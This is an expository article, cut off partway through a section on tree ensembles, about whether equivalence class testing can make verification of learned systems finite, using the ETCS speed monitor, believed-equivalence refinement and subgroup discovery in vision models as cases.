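# Equivalence classes for learned behaviour: can verification be reduced to a finite number of regions?

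## What equivalence classes do in testing, and what learned systems lack

Equivalence class testing, or equivalence partitioning, is a software testing technique that sorts a program's possible inputs into groups whose members should all lead to the same kind of behaviour. The tester runs one or a few members of each group to represent the rest. Almost every program accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so most claims that a finite set of tests has checked a program rely on some such grouping. The technique developed around programs that people write rule by rule. Engineers now also have to assess systems that learn their behaviour from examples, such as obstacle detectors for driverless trains and vision systems for cars. A finite effort can verify such a system if its behaviour also falls into a manageable number of groups. Otherwise, part of the assessment still relies on sampling.

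### A program with three branches

Take a program that computes the price of a museum ticket from the visitor's age in whole years:

```
if age < 6:         price = 0
else if age < 15:   price = 5
else:               price = 10
```

Two ages are equivalent if "age < 6" has the same truth value for both, and so does "age < 15". This is an equivalence relation because every age is equivalent to itself; if a is equivalent to b, then b is equivalent to a; and if a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c. Any equivalence relation partitions its set into classes that do not overlap and together cover the set. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2026) constructs input classes for larger programs in the same way, from the branch conditions in the source code. Each combination of true and false that some input satisfies forms one class, so k conditions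 give at most 2^k classes. The ticket program's two conditions have four combinations, but nobody is under 6 without also being under 15, so there are three classes: 0 to 5, 6 to 14, and 15 upwards.

The last property in the definition, transitivity, rules out some groupings that look natural. For example, "nearly the same output" is not an equivalence relation, because a steering angle of 10 degrees is within one degree of 11, and 11 is within one degree of 12, but 10 and 12 are two degrees apart. A tester who wants to group outputs by closeness has to fix the intervals beforehand.

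A region is any part of a partition, whether or not anyone has shown that its members behave alike. An equivalence class is a region whose members are alike in the respect that matters for the test. Treating a region as an equivalence class relies on the uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that any member of the region is as good a test as any other. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) illustrates this with a car's braking system, whose speed input is divided into 0–5, 5–30, 30–80 and 80–200 km/h. Under the hypothesis, tests at 3.1 and 4.9 km/h have the same result, as do tests at 35 and 72 km/h.

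The hypothesis can be false. Suppose that the programmer of the ticket machine typed "age <= 6" by mistake. Tests at ages 3, 10 and 40 all pass, and six-year-olds still get in free. The region from 6 to 14 comes from the museum's price list, but the faulty program draws its line one year higher, and that line runs through the region. Age 6 is a counterexample to the claimed uniformity, and the remedy is a refinement: the tester splits the region into the single age 6 and the ages 7 to 14. Slips of this kind tend to sit at the edges of regions, which is why testers add boundary values, in this case 5, 6, 14 and 15. (Whether one test per region finds more faults than the same number of random tests is a separate question.)

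So there are always two partitions. The tester can read one from the requirements but has to make assumptions about the other, which depends on how the program was actually written.

### The train speed monitor

For a long time, test methods with a proof of completeness worked only where a tester could enumerate the inputs. *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (Peleska, 2013) still listed large data types as a research challenge. Huang and Peleska then published a theory that Braunstein, Haxthausen and colleagues (2014) applied to a real piece of railway equipment in *Complete Model-Based Equivalence Class Testing for the ETCS Ceiling Speed Monitor*.

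The ceiling speed monitor is part of the on-board computer in trains that run under the European Train Control System (ETCS). It compares the train's estimated speed v with the speed limit L, shows a status to the driver and triggers the brakes if the train goes too fast. For limits up to 110 km/h, the warning starts when v exceeds L by more than 4 km/h, the service brake intervenes when the excess is above 5.5 km/h, and the emergency brake intervenes when it is above 7.5 km/h. For higher limits, these margins grow with L, up to 5, 10 and 15 km/h. A further input r records a national rule for releasing the emergency brake. If r = 1, the monitor may release the brake as soon as the train is back within the limit. If r = 0, the train must first come to a standstill.

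Speeds are in principle real numbers, so the monitor has infinitely many possible inputs. But it has only five internal states (normal, overspeed, warning, service brake, emergency brake) and a handful of outputs. *Effective Infinite-State Model Checking by Input Equivalence Class Partitioning* describes controllers that take in analogue data and make a finite number of decisions as common in safety-critical engineering.

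Braunstein and colleagues group the states before they group the inputs. Two states are equivalent if every non-empty sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. The states "normal" and "overspeed" are equivalent because, although the driver's display differs between them, the monitor reacts the same way in both to whatever speed comes next. This leaves four state classes. For an input c and a state class i, let j(c, i) be the class that the monitor reaches and h(c, i) the output that it produces. Two inputs c and c′ belong to the same region exactly when j(c, i) = j(c′, i) and h(c, i) = h(c′, i) for every i. With n state classes and q possible outputs, there are at most n·q results for each state class, so there are at most (n·q)^n regions, however many inputs exist. The monitor has six. In the table, w, s and e are the margins of the warning, the service brake and the emergency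 brake.

| Region | Condition | Input chosen for testing (v, L, r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 < v ≤ L and r = 0 | 60, 90, 0 |
| 2 | v = 0, or v ≤ L and r = 1 | 60, 90, 1 |
| 3 | L < v ≤ L + w | 152, 150, 0 |
| 4 | L + w < v ≤ L + s | 125, 120, 1 |
| 5 | L + s < v ≤ L + e | 66, 60, 0 |
| 6 | v > L + e | 260, 230, 0 |

The conditions are the guard conditions of the monitor's model, which determine when it passes from one state to another. Inputs from regions 1 and 2 have the same effect in every state class except one. After emergency braking, an input from region 2 releases the brake and an input from region 1 does not. If the researchers had looked only at a train in normal running, they would have merged the two regions.

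With one input per region, the monitor becomes a machine with six inputs and four states. The W-method, a procedure from the 1970s, can test such machines, and its reasoning also appears in exhaustive testing of timed automata (state machines with clocks). Each test first brings the machine into a known state, using either no input or one input from region 4, 5 or 6. Three arbitrary inputs follow, two to reach up to two states that the real system might have beyond those in the model, and one to try a transition. A final input tells the states apart. On trains with a service brake, an input from region 3 is enough for this because it produces a different output in each of the four state classes. The method gives 216 sequences of four inputs and 648 of five. Each additional state the tester allows for multiplies these numbers by six. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines*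 (2021) notes for its own test strategies that the suite's size depends on the difference between the assumed number of states and the number in the model.

Such a test suite is complete if every correct system passes it and every incorrect system fails at least one test. No finite suite can achieve this against all conceivable faults, so the proof covers a fault domain, a stated collection of systems that the tested one might turn out to be. Braunstein and colleagues assume the following about the system under test:

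- It has the same input, internal and output variables as the model.
- While switched off, it agrees with the model on inputs and outputs.
- It produces only finitely many output values and internal values.
- It has no more than m state classes, with m = 6 in the suite above.
- Wherever a region of the model overlaps a region of the real system, one of the regions that the tester uses lies entirely inside the overlap.
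- The tester can reliably reset it before each test.

The condition about overlaps states the uniformity hypothesis exactly. The table's six regions satisfy it if a faulty monitor still uses the right guard conditions and errs only in what it does afterwards. If a programmer may also have got a threshold wrong, the tester needs finer regions. For this case, Braunstein and colleagues used 69 regions and 273 test cases. The count roughly fits a suite that allows for no extra states, since four ways to reach a state times 69 inputs make 276. Their technical report *A SysML Test Model and Test Suite* (Braunstein, Peleska and colleagues, 2014) includes heuristics for refining the regions, based on case distinctions in the requirements, boundary values and dividing the input space into small boxes.

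The researchers also tried the suites on three deliberately faulty versions of the monitor. Tests that visited every state found none of the faults. Tests that took every transition found two, as did a suite that covered all written requirements. Both equivalence class suites found all three, and a tool generated each suite in under a minute. Because there were only three faults, built mainly for illustration, the experiment is weak evidence of how often the method would outperform the others in practice. The proof is stronger support for the method, but it depends on the six assumptions.

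Huang and Peleska have since extended the theory to outputs with infinitely many values, provided that each transition computes its output by a formula from a known finite list. One input per region is then not always enough, because different formulas can give the same value at some inputs. For example, 2x and x² both give 4 at x = 2. The tester needs an input in every overlap of two possible conditions, and inputs at which different formulas give different values. In a worked example over the integers, with six conditions (such as x ≤ 0, or x even) and five formulas, their general upper bound is 210 test inputs. Four inputs (−11, −2, 7 and 14) are enough, even though the conditions divide the integers into eight regions. To test with so few inputs, the tester must already know a finite list containing every condition and formula the system might use, and an upper bound on its number of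 states.

### What is missing in a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which may number in the millions or many more, until the outputs on example data are close to the desired ones. The learned function is called a policy when its input is an observation of the current situation and its output is an action, such as braking or steering.

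The program that runs a network performs much the same multiplications and additions for every input. Almost any single image therefore executes all of the code, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out, so code coverage, which shows testers of ordinary programs what they have missed, provides no information. A unit that replaces negative values with zero does act as a kind of branch, but no requirement refers to such a unit, for example by specifying that it should switch on when a pedestrian appears. In the ticket program, by contrast, the condition "age < 6" is in the code because it is in the price list.

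The same white paper also calls equivalence classes "extremely difficult to define" when the input is a set of pixels. A railway engineer can divide speeds at 94 km/h, but no brightness value of any one pixel separates images with a person on the track from images without one. Boundary values are also hard to choose. *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that it is unclear where the boundaries of the valid inputs lie for a learning algorithm.

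Learned systems often also lack a specification, meaning a statement of required behaviour precise enough to decide whether an output is acceptable. Wiesbrock and Großmann contrast the extensive, detailed requirements of conventional embedded systems with the poor requirements of learned ones, which have to work in an open operational design domain (the conditions under which a system is designed to work). Developers turn to learning largely because they cannot write down the rules, such as a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian in a road scene, so the lack of a specification is to be expected.

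Formal specifications for networks exist, but they usually cover something narrower. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes them as a condition on the input and a condition on the output. In one of his examples, a developer wants to replace an image classifier f with a smaller and faster one, g. If the input condition allows every possible image, f and g must give the same label to all of them, which is highly unlikely in practice. A more realistic version requires agreement only on a finite set of images, or on all images that closely resemble a member of that set. Each version is precise enough for a proof, but the proof would not show that the shared label is right.

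The inputs to a learned system can still be divided into a finite number of regions. An image classifier with ten labels and no memory has a single state class, so by the counting argument above its inputs fall into at most ten regions, not many more than the monitor's. But the classifier has no short conditions for assigning inputs to regions, like those in the middle column of the monitor's table. Testers also lack a credible list of the faults that training may have left, and without one they cannot choose regions fine enough to satisfy the condition about overlaps.

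### Inputs, internal states and situations

The phrase "learned state space" can refer to different sets, and a partition of one is not a partition of another. It may mean the inputs, such as all images a camera can produce. It may mean the internal states, which consist of the values of all units while the network processes an input and anything it stores between inputs. Or it may mean the situations the system reaches over time, where its earlier actions have helped shape what it now observes.

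In the speed monitor, the three sets are easy to keep apart. The inputs are v, L and r, the internal states are the five from "normal" to "emergency brake", and a situation includes the moving train, whose speed falls after the monitor has braked. For learned systems, results about one set are easily mistaken for results about another. Suppose an obstacle detector classifies 99 of 100 images correctly. Whether the train stops in time depends on which images follow one another as it approaches the obstacle. The train hits the obstacle if the errors persist for the whole approach, as they might for a certain kind of obstacle, but when errors are scattered over single images, the detector may classify a later image correctly in time for the train to stop.

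### Four senses of "the same"

A partition also depends on how the members of a region are supposed to be alike. At least four criteria are in use, and they support different conclusions.

Sameness of output is the easiest kind of equivalence to check, since it requires no specification. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses it for a neural network that detects obstacles on the track ahead of a freight train. Two images belong to the same class if a continuous path of images connects them and the network outputs "obstacle" for every image on the path. The images with the output "obstacle" form several disconnected classes. A real obstacle may produce an image outside all of these classes, and the network then outputs "no obstacle". That output therefore covers both images of an empty track and images of overlooked obstacles,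 even though overlooking an obstacle may kill people.

Two inputs may instead have the same verdict: both pass or both fail against the specification. This is usually what matters for a safety claim, and it does not require equal outputs. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* expresses a requirement as a state, an input and a set of admissible outputs, and any output in the set passes. Similarly, a car that brakes a little harder than another before the same crossing may be just as acceptable. Sameness of verdict does require a specification, or at least someone who can judge each case.

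Wiesbrock and Großmann adapt a weaker form of the uniformity hypothesis to learned systems, in which the probability that a test fails should not depend on which member of a region the tester picks. A trained network with fixed weights normally returns the same output for the same input, so a single fully specified image either fails or passes. The probability comes from details that the description of a region leaves open. For example, "a teenager between 0.80 and 1.65 metres tall" fits countless images that differ in light, posture and background. Under the hypothesis, the failure rate would be about the same for the shorter and the taller teenagers in the region. Failure rates are properties of groups of inputs, so this version gives up the relation between individual inputs that originally defined equivalence classes. A passed test therefore contributes one observation to an estimate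 of the failure rate, but no longer implies that the other inputs in the region would pass.

The remaining sense, the same future behaviour, applies to states and situations. Two of them are equivalent if equal inputs will produce equal outputs from now on, which is why "normal" and "overspeed" could be merged in the speed monitor. This is stricter than requiring only the next outputs to be equal, because two states may produce equal outputs for a hundred steps and then differ. It is also looser in one respect, because the present outputs may differ, as they do on the driver's display.

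Some of these senses imply others. If all members of a region have the same verdict, the failure rate is uniform, either 0 throughout or 1 throughout. A uniform failure rate does not imply uniform verdicts, because a region with an even failure rate of 1 per cent contains both passes and failures. Equal outputs imply equal verdicts only if the requirement is also the same for both inputs, as the example of the overlooked obstacle shows.

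### When a partition is useful

Given a verdict for every input, a partition with uniform verdicts always exists, and it needs no more than two regions. Put all inputs that the system handles correctly into one region and all the rest into the other. Every member of the first passes and every member of the second fails, by construction. This holds for the largest neural network as much as for the ticket program, where the two regions would be "every age except 6" and "6". (Where competent people disagree about the right output, for a badly blurred image say, the verdict is undefined, and the problem lies with the specification.)

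The two-region partition is useless for testing, because locating its border requires already knowing every fault of the system, and checking whether the second region is empty is the whole verification problem. At the opposite extreme, each input can form its own region. These regions are also uniform and their membership is clear, but even greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels would need about 10^1888 of them. Uniform regions therefore always exist, but a partition must meet five requirements to be as useful for testing a learned system as the six regions were for the speed monitor.

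The number of regions after refinement must be small enough that someone can test or prove something about every region within a budget of time and money. Allowing for wrong thresholds increased the speed monitor's regions from 6 to 69, and a learned system may need far more splitting before its regions are uniform.

A region must be describable, meaning that an engineer or a regulator should be able to state what it contains without listing its members, as in "faster than the limit, but by less than the warning margin". Testers need the description to generate new members, and operators need it to keep the system out of a region that failed.

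The set of regions must be complete, meaning that every input or situation that can occur in the intended use belongs to some region. A tester can check this with arithmetic when the input is three numbers, but for street scenes has to argue that no kind of scene has been left out.

It must be easy to assign a new input to its region without first knowing the verdict. For the speed monitor, this takes a few numerical comparisons. The two-region partition fails this requirement because the only way to place an input is to run the system and judge the result, which is the test the partition was meant to avoid.

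Finally, there must be evidence that the regions are uniform, in whichever of the four senses the safety claim relies on. The strength of this evidence varies widely. For the speed monitor, it is a proof under listed assumptions. Believed equivalence, described by Cheng and Yan (2021) in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, is at the weak end. Experts declare a region uniform and all available test cases are consistent with this, but the region must be split if a new case contradicts it. The requirements also conflict with each other. Fewer, larger regions take less testing and are simpler to describe, but each contains more inputs that could be exceptions.

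## Dividing inputs by the kinds of situation people recognise

People can tell at a glance whether an image shows a person on the track, day or night, and a dry or wet road. Engineers who test driving systems therefore often define regions by what an input depicts. In this section, the learned state space is the set of inputs, although the regions are described by the situation in front of the camera.

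### From categories to regions

The tester lists the categories that describe the ODD, such as light and weather, and the possible values of each, chosen so that every input has exactly one value per category. Each combination of one value per category is a region. For example, light may be day, dusk or night; weather may be clear, rain, fog or snow; the road may be straight, a bend or a junction; and the object ahead may be a pedestrian, a cyclist, a vehicle or nothing. This gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 144 regions, one of which is "night, rain, bend, cyclist". The regions form a partition only if the tester also decides unclear cases, such as whether sleet counts as rain or snow.

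Klaus Grimm and Matthias Grochtmann turned this procedure into the classification tree method in 1993. They draw the categories as branches of a tree and the values as leaves, and a leaf can branch again. For example, dividing vehicles into cars, lorries and buses raises the number of regions from 144 to 216. The tester builds a test by picking one leaf from each category, and some tools let the tester assign each leaf a probability of occurrence. The method has no rule for choosing the categories.

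For driving systems, the categories usually come from a standard description of the ODD. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) uses the six-layer model of Scholtes and colleagues to plan recordings for driving datasets. The layers range from the road itself to other road users and the weather. The planners compare existing datasets with the categories and schedule new recordings to fill the gaps. They also describe the sensors, because a camera's position determines which parts of a scene it records. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) automates the sorting. Its classifiers express features of a drive as formulas about how the scene changes over time, assign recorded drives to classes and show which classes are missing from the recordings.

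The same approach exists in aviation. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) tests a dataset of simulated near mid-air collisions in two steps, following objectives of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The first step checks whether the data are spread adequately over the ODD's parameters, and the second checks whether the required combinations occur. The order matters because filling a gap found in the first step adds data, which changes the combinations and would invalidate an earlier check of them.

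### Counting the combinations

A realistic ODD has far more than four categories. Cheng and Yan note that the number can easily reach 50. Even with two values each, 50 categories have 2^50 combinations, or about 1.1 × 10^15. At one test per second, testing each combination once would take about 36 million years.

In its pairwise form, combinatorial testing requires only that every pair of values from two different categories occur together in at least one test. There are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 ways to choose two categories and four combinations of values for each choice, so 4,900 tests are always enough. For triples, there are 19,600 choices of three categories with eight combinations each.

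| What must occur in the tests | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Every combination of all 50 values | 2^50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Every combination of three values | at most 156,800 |
| Every combination of two values | at most 4,900 |

These upper bounds allow a separate test for each pair or triple, but a single test contains 1,225 pairs. If all combinations are physically possible, 14 tests can cover all four combinations of values for every pair. The construction numbers the categories from 0 to 49 in six-digit binary. One test gives every category its first value, and another gives every category its second value. For each of the six digit positions, one further test gives the second value to the categories with a 1 in that position and the first value to the rest, and another test does the reverse. Any two categories differ in at least one digit, so the two tests for that digit cover both combinations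 in which their values differ, and the first two tests cover the other two combinations.

Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by assuming that each fault appears whenever two particular values meet, whatever the values of the other 48 categories. It finds such faults but can miss one that needs three values, such as a white lorry, a snow-covered road and low sun. The 14 tests contain only six of the eight combinations of values in the categories numbered 0, 1 and 2. Even 4,900 tests would enter at most one region in 230 billion. A passed test that includes rain and darkness is therefore taken to represent all 2^48 regions that share this pair, and the uniformity hypothesis has to hold across all of them.

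*WM-Cov* (2026) measures how thoroughly a set of tests covers a simulated driving environment. It counts pairs of values as well as single values because driving failures often come from an interaction between context and behaviour. Its categories include the operational design domain (ODD), the type of failure and the interaction between road users. Cov_d is the share of category d's values that occur in the tests, and Cov_pair is the share of selected pairs that do. The overall score is α · Σ w_d · Cov_d + (1 − α) · Cov_pair, where the tester chooses the weights w_d and α. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean that the tests have found 90 per cent of the failures. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar criticism, that neither equivalence classes nor combinatorial testing provides a systematic way to determine how much coverage is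 meaningful.

### Believed equivalence

The regions so far rest on the judgement of whoever chose the categories. Cheng and Yan's believed equivalence makes this judgement open to contradiction by defining it relative to the tests that exist. Let f be the system, D a finite set of test cases and C₁, …, C_m the categories. An evaluation function evl assigns a value, such as pass or fail, to each input together with its output. The system f demonstrates believed equivalence under D if the following holds for any two test cases x and y in D:

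if C_i(x) = C_i(y) for every category i, then evl(x, f(x)) = evl(y, f(y)).

Cheng and Yan illustrate this with a network that detects vehicles ahead. Two categories, time (day or night) and front vehicle (present or absent), give four regions, and nine test images are spread over them. The evaluation function checks whether the network's answer matches what the image shows. Believed equivalence holds if the network is right on all images in a region or wrong on all of them.

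A region therefore meets the definition of believed equivalence if all its test cases fail, just as it does if they all pass. A region with one test case or none also meets it, because there are no conflicting results. This means that running one test in each region always demonstrates believed equivalence, however the system behaves on other inputs. The definition becomes informative only as testers add more cases to the same region.

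Suppose that experts treat all images with sunny weather and a straight road as equivalent because they expect the network to detect a vehicle in any of them. A test drive then produces an image of a white vehicle on a straight, snow-covered road in sunny weather, and the network fails to detect the vehicle. This image has the same category values as the earlier ones but a different evaluation, so the images in the class are not equivalent.

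The developers can change the network until it detects the vehicle. If they keep the network as it is, they have to refine the categories with a cut or an expansion. A *cut* splits one value of an existing category, for example by dividing "vehicle present" into white vehicles and vehicles of other colours. An *expansion* adds a new category, such as whether there is snow. Both give the failing conditions a region of their own, which an operator can then exclude from the ODD, but neither improves the detector.

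A cut can fail because it may leave the new case grouped with the old cases it contradicts. An expansion always restores consistency. The proof only requires a category that has one value for all the old test cases and another for the new one, and even the new image's file name would meet this condition. Snow is a better choice because people can recognise it in future images. The formal definition does not capture this advantage, so a useful refinement still depends on an expert's explanation of the failure.

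Refinement also creates combinations that the existing tests may not cover. If a counterexample splits one value in the example with 50 categories, the new value has to be tested with both values of each of the 49 other categories, which takes at most 49 × 2 = 98 additional tests. Cheng and Yan's general bound is looser and gives 200 here. A single refinement therefore requires few additional tests, and the total number depends mostly on how many refinements a system needs before new tests stop producing counterexamples.

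### Placing a cut between numbers

A person chooses how to refine categories like snow, but when the inputs are numbers, such as speeds and distances, a program can choose where to split them. Each input variable is then a category whose values are intervals, and the regions are boxes. A counterexample x′ lies in the same box as an earlier test case that had a different evaluation, and the program has to find a threshold on one variable that separates the two.

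Many thresholds would usually restore consistency, so Cheng and Yan add two optional conditions on the cut. The threshold must keep a minimum distance from the existing test cases, and every input within a distance ε of x′ in each variable must have the same evaluation as x′. The program maximises ε so that the new region contains more than a single point.

Their analytical method solves this problem by mixed-integer linear programming, which is optimisation with linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. It works for networks whose units replace negative values with zero, if the inputs are bounded and the evaluation function is linear. Each unit is linear once it is fixed as on or off, and a variable that is either 0 or 1 can record which. The solution guarantees that no adversarial example, a slight change of input that alters the result, lies within ε of x′. The calculation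 is too demanding for large modern networks.

The method that needs less computation uses the nearest neighbours of x′ among the existing test cases. The published illustration uses three. Starting from x′, the program moves towards each neighbour in steps of fixed size until the evaluation changes, then places the cut according to the shortest distance covered. This requires only a limited number of runs of the network, but it checks three directions out of infinitely many and could step over a small region where the behaviour differs.

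### Trials on steering and cruise control

Cheng and Yan tried automatic refinement on two small networks trained on data from published driving examples. One keeps a car in its lane by using six inputs, including sideways speed, distance from the lane's centre and the previous steering angle, to set the steering angle. The other sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed (two more inputs stayed fixed). The evaluation function sorted each network's output into five classes, such as "strong left" or "slow braking". The trials were therefore about whether inputs gave the same class of output, not whether they gave the same verdict.

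Each input started with one interval, so there was a single region. The program then added cuts whenever a new test case contradicted an old one. Each number of regions below is the product of the interval counts.

| | Lane following | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Regions after 1,000 test cases | 50,960 | 5,967 |
| Test cases in total | 80,000 | 10,000 |
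| Intervals per input at the end | 41, 22, 18, 15, 16, 3 | 307, 70, 5 |
| Regions at the end | about 11.7 million | 107,450 |

The number of cuts grew more slowly as testing went on. In the lane-following trial, the six inputs had a total of 106 intervals after 40,000 test cases and 115 after 80,000. The researchers attribute the slowdown to new test cases mostly agreeing with old ones. But at least 99 per cent of the 11.7 million regions contained no test case, and a new case that falls into an empty region has no earlier case to contradict. The slowdown is therefore only weak evidence that the regions had become uniform.

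The borders also depend on the order in which the program tries the inputs. In the lane-following trial, it began with sideways speed, which had 28 intervals after 1,000 test cases. When the program tried the inputs in reverse order, sideways speed still had only one interval after 1,000 test cases. Boxes also fit many networks poorly. If the border between "straight" and "left turn" slants across two inputs, no finite number of cuts parallel to the axes makes every box uniform, although more cuts shrink the mixed boxes along the border.

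Both networks have only a few numerical inputs, yet refinement still produced many more regions than test cases. For camera images, a program cannot produce useful regions by dividing them by individual pixel values, so the regions again depend on categories that people recognise.

### Failures inside and across the categories

A network may respond to features that no one listed as a category. It can then fail on a hidden subgroup, a set of inputs that have something in common and an error rate far above average. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that skin lesion classifiers do worse on melanomas and on darker skin, a weakness that good overall accuracy can conceal.

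Several research groups have written programs that search for such subgroups. Early programs tried combinations of recorded attributes. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that this works only if someone has specified the right attributes and recorded them in the data. Later methods look for clusters in a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each image before it produces an answer.

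Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. They gave a publicly available image classifier 202,599 portraits of celebrities and counted every top answer other than "person" as an error. The classifier got 94.44 per cent right. Human annotators had already labelled the portraits with 40 attributes, and a search over single attributes and pairs of attributes ranked women wearing hats as the worst subgroup, with errors on 69 per cent of its 2,947 images. All seven weak subgroups that the researchers list involve hats, probably because the classifier treated the hat as the main object and answered "artifact".

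Here the human categories did reveal a severe weakness that a good average had hidden. But the classifier was still right on 31 per cent of the region "woman with hat", so that region is not uniform. Hats also do not explain most of the errors. The classifier was wrong on 44 per cent of the 9,795 people with hats who were not bald, which is about 4,300 of the roughly 11,300 errors in the whole dataset.

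The researchers then ran three methods that do not use the attributes and measured how far each method's top subgroup overlapped with the five worst attribute pairs. The measure is the number of images in both groups divided by the number in at least one of them, so identical groups score 1. The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.32. Spotlight, which clusters the classifier's own embeddings, scored highest. Its top subgroup had 4,050 images with an error rate of 92 per cent, and about 1,700 of them were also in the group of women wearing hats.

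Spotlight's subgroup comes closer to uniform failure than any attribute pair in the comparison, partly because Spotlight looks for images with large errors. However, the researchers could not work out what the subgroup's 4,050 images had in common, even by looking at samples. Another method, Domino, put 64 per cent of all the errors into its top subgroup, so those errors are unlikely to share a single cause. The experiment does not show whether the low overlap arises because the classifier has weaknesses outside the human categories or because these methods mix several weaknesses together.

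Konforti and colleagues used datasets in which the failing subgroups were already known. In one, most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water, so a network can learn to rely on the background and misclassify a landbird photographed over water. The researchers trained networks that first predict concepts chosen by people, such as a bird's size, and then compute the label from them. Their method collects the misclassified images, finds which concepts most influenced the wrong answers, and clusters the images by the network's predictions of those concepts.

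The researchers matched each known subgroup to the most similar discovered one and took the ten images most typical of the discovered subgroup. On four datasets, 78 to 100 per cent of these images belonged to the known subgroup with the new method, compared with 41 to 86 per cent with Domino and at most 21 per cent with simple clustering that had no information about errors. Across all images in the matched subgroups, the shares were 66 to 95 per cent for the new method and 2 to 58 per cent for Domino. The choice of method therefore strongly affects which failures a tester sees.

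The results also show that the obvious category, landbirds on water, is coarse. The network classified about 80 per cent of these images correctly, and one cluster of errors arose where it also wrongly predicted "medium size", a concept that belongs to waterbirds in about 94 per cent of cases. In other subgroups the network predicted the main concepts correctly but still gave the wrong label, because their combination was rare in training. In a dataset of faces, for example, blond people without a big nose made up about 1.5 per cent of the men and about 22 per cent of the women. This combination involves three attributes, so a test suite that covers only pairs of attributes may not contain it.

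These success rates may not carry over to harder tasks. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks for subgroup discovery mostly use one label per image and simplified correlations, such as the one between birds and backgrounds. A driving system has to find several objects in each image, and no one knows in advance which subgroups it will fail on.

Searching many combinations also produces false alarms. With 50 categories of two values each, there are 4,900 pairs to examine, and if one harmless pair in a thousand looks bad by chance, the search will wrongly flag about five. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore treats search results as candidates until a separate procedure confirms them. In one of its tests of language models, a search returned a combination of two properties with an 88 per cent error rate and a combination of three with 95 per cent, but the paper does not count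 either as a confirmed finding.

### Assigning real images to categories

People had labelled every one of the portraits, which is unusual. Such labels are scarce for street scenes, so Gannamaneni and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to assign the attributes. They checked 60 images per attribute by hand. In a dataset of railway scenes, only 42 per cent of the pedestrians that CLIP had labelled "young" were young.

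Wrong labels put inputs in the wrong regions and so distort the measured error rates. When CLIP labelled the attributes of the portraits, the error rate for women with hats appeared to be 38 per cent instead of 69. A statistical correction based on CLIP's known error rates raised the estimate to 61 per cent. It is therefore hard to meet the requirement that new inputs be easy to assign to a region when the inputs are images, even if the region has a simple name.

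The researchers used this correction to examine three public models that detect pedestrians, leaving out pedestrians who appeared very small in the image. On a dataset of American street scenes, the worst of the five top-ranked subgroups contained 14 per cent of the pedestrians and had an estimated error rate of 22 per cent, against an average of about 6 per cent. On European street scenes, the worst subgroup's estimated rate was about 10 per cent, against an average of about 1.5 per cent. Partial concealment, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the weak subgroups of these two models. On the railway scenes, the average error rate was 54 per cent, the estimate for the worst subgroup was 100 per cent, and age was the main attribute.

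### Why requirements still use human categories

The evidence counts against treating human categories as equivalence classes, but safety engineers have a good reason to keep using these categories. Engineers have to write requirements before the network exists, and those requirements must apply to whatever network the developers eventually install. "Detect a pedestrian at night in the rain" meets both conditions, but a requirement based on a cluster of embeddings does not, because retraining the network can change the clusters. Operators can also use human categories to decide when to suspend a service, such as when it snows, which they can't do with clusters.

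Gannamaneni and colleagues similarly argue that subgroups described in terms of the ODD fit into a safety argument, since the standards and guidance for such arguments in the car, aviation and railway industries also refer to the ODD. Developers can also use the subgroups to decide which additional images to collect. Gannamaneni and colleagues concede that any list of concepts for an ODD is incomplete and that the test data may not cover the whole domain. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) attributes the difficulty to the open world, which no formal description can fully capture, and adds that because perception systems are brittle, it is hard to infer from sampled scenarios that coverage is sufficient.

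The reply is convincing about how to state requirements, but it gives no reason to expect a network to behave uniformly within a category. Testers can accommodate both points by using subgroup discovery to refine the categories. Once someone notices that the errors involve hats, "wearing a hat" can become a category with its own tests and requirement. Developers can still retrain a network on a subgroup that nobody can describe, such as Spotlight's 4,050 portraits, but they cannot write that subgroup into the conditions of use.

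## Dividing inputs by the internal structure of the trained model

A model can behave differently on inputs that people would put in the same category. A tester with access to the trained model can instead group inputs by how the model computes their outputs. In this section, the learned state space is still the set of inputs, but the model's internal states determine the boundaries between regions. For some models, a program can list all the regions and give the output of each.

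### Tree ensembles

A decision tree is a learned model that works much like the ticket program. It compares one input variable at a time with a threshold, and each answer leads either to another comparison or to a leaf, which holds the output. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. A tree with d comparisons on every path has 2^d leaves, so it divides the inputs into at most 2^d regions, each with a single output.

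Because one tree tends to fit its training data too closely, developers usually combine several in an ensemble. A random forest averages the outputs of trees trained on random parts of the data. A gradient boosting machine adds the outputs of trees that are each trained to correct the errors of the trees before them. In both, inputs that reach the same leaf in every tree have the same output. With B trees of depth d, there are 2^(d·B) ways to pick one leaf from each tree, or about 1.8 × 10^75 for 25 trees of depth 10.

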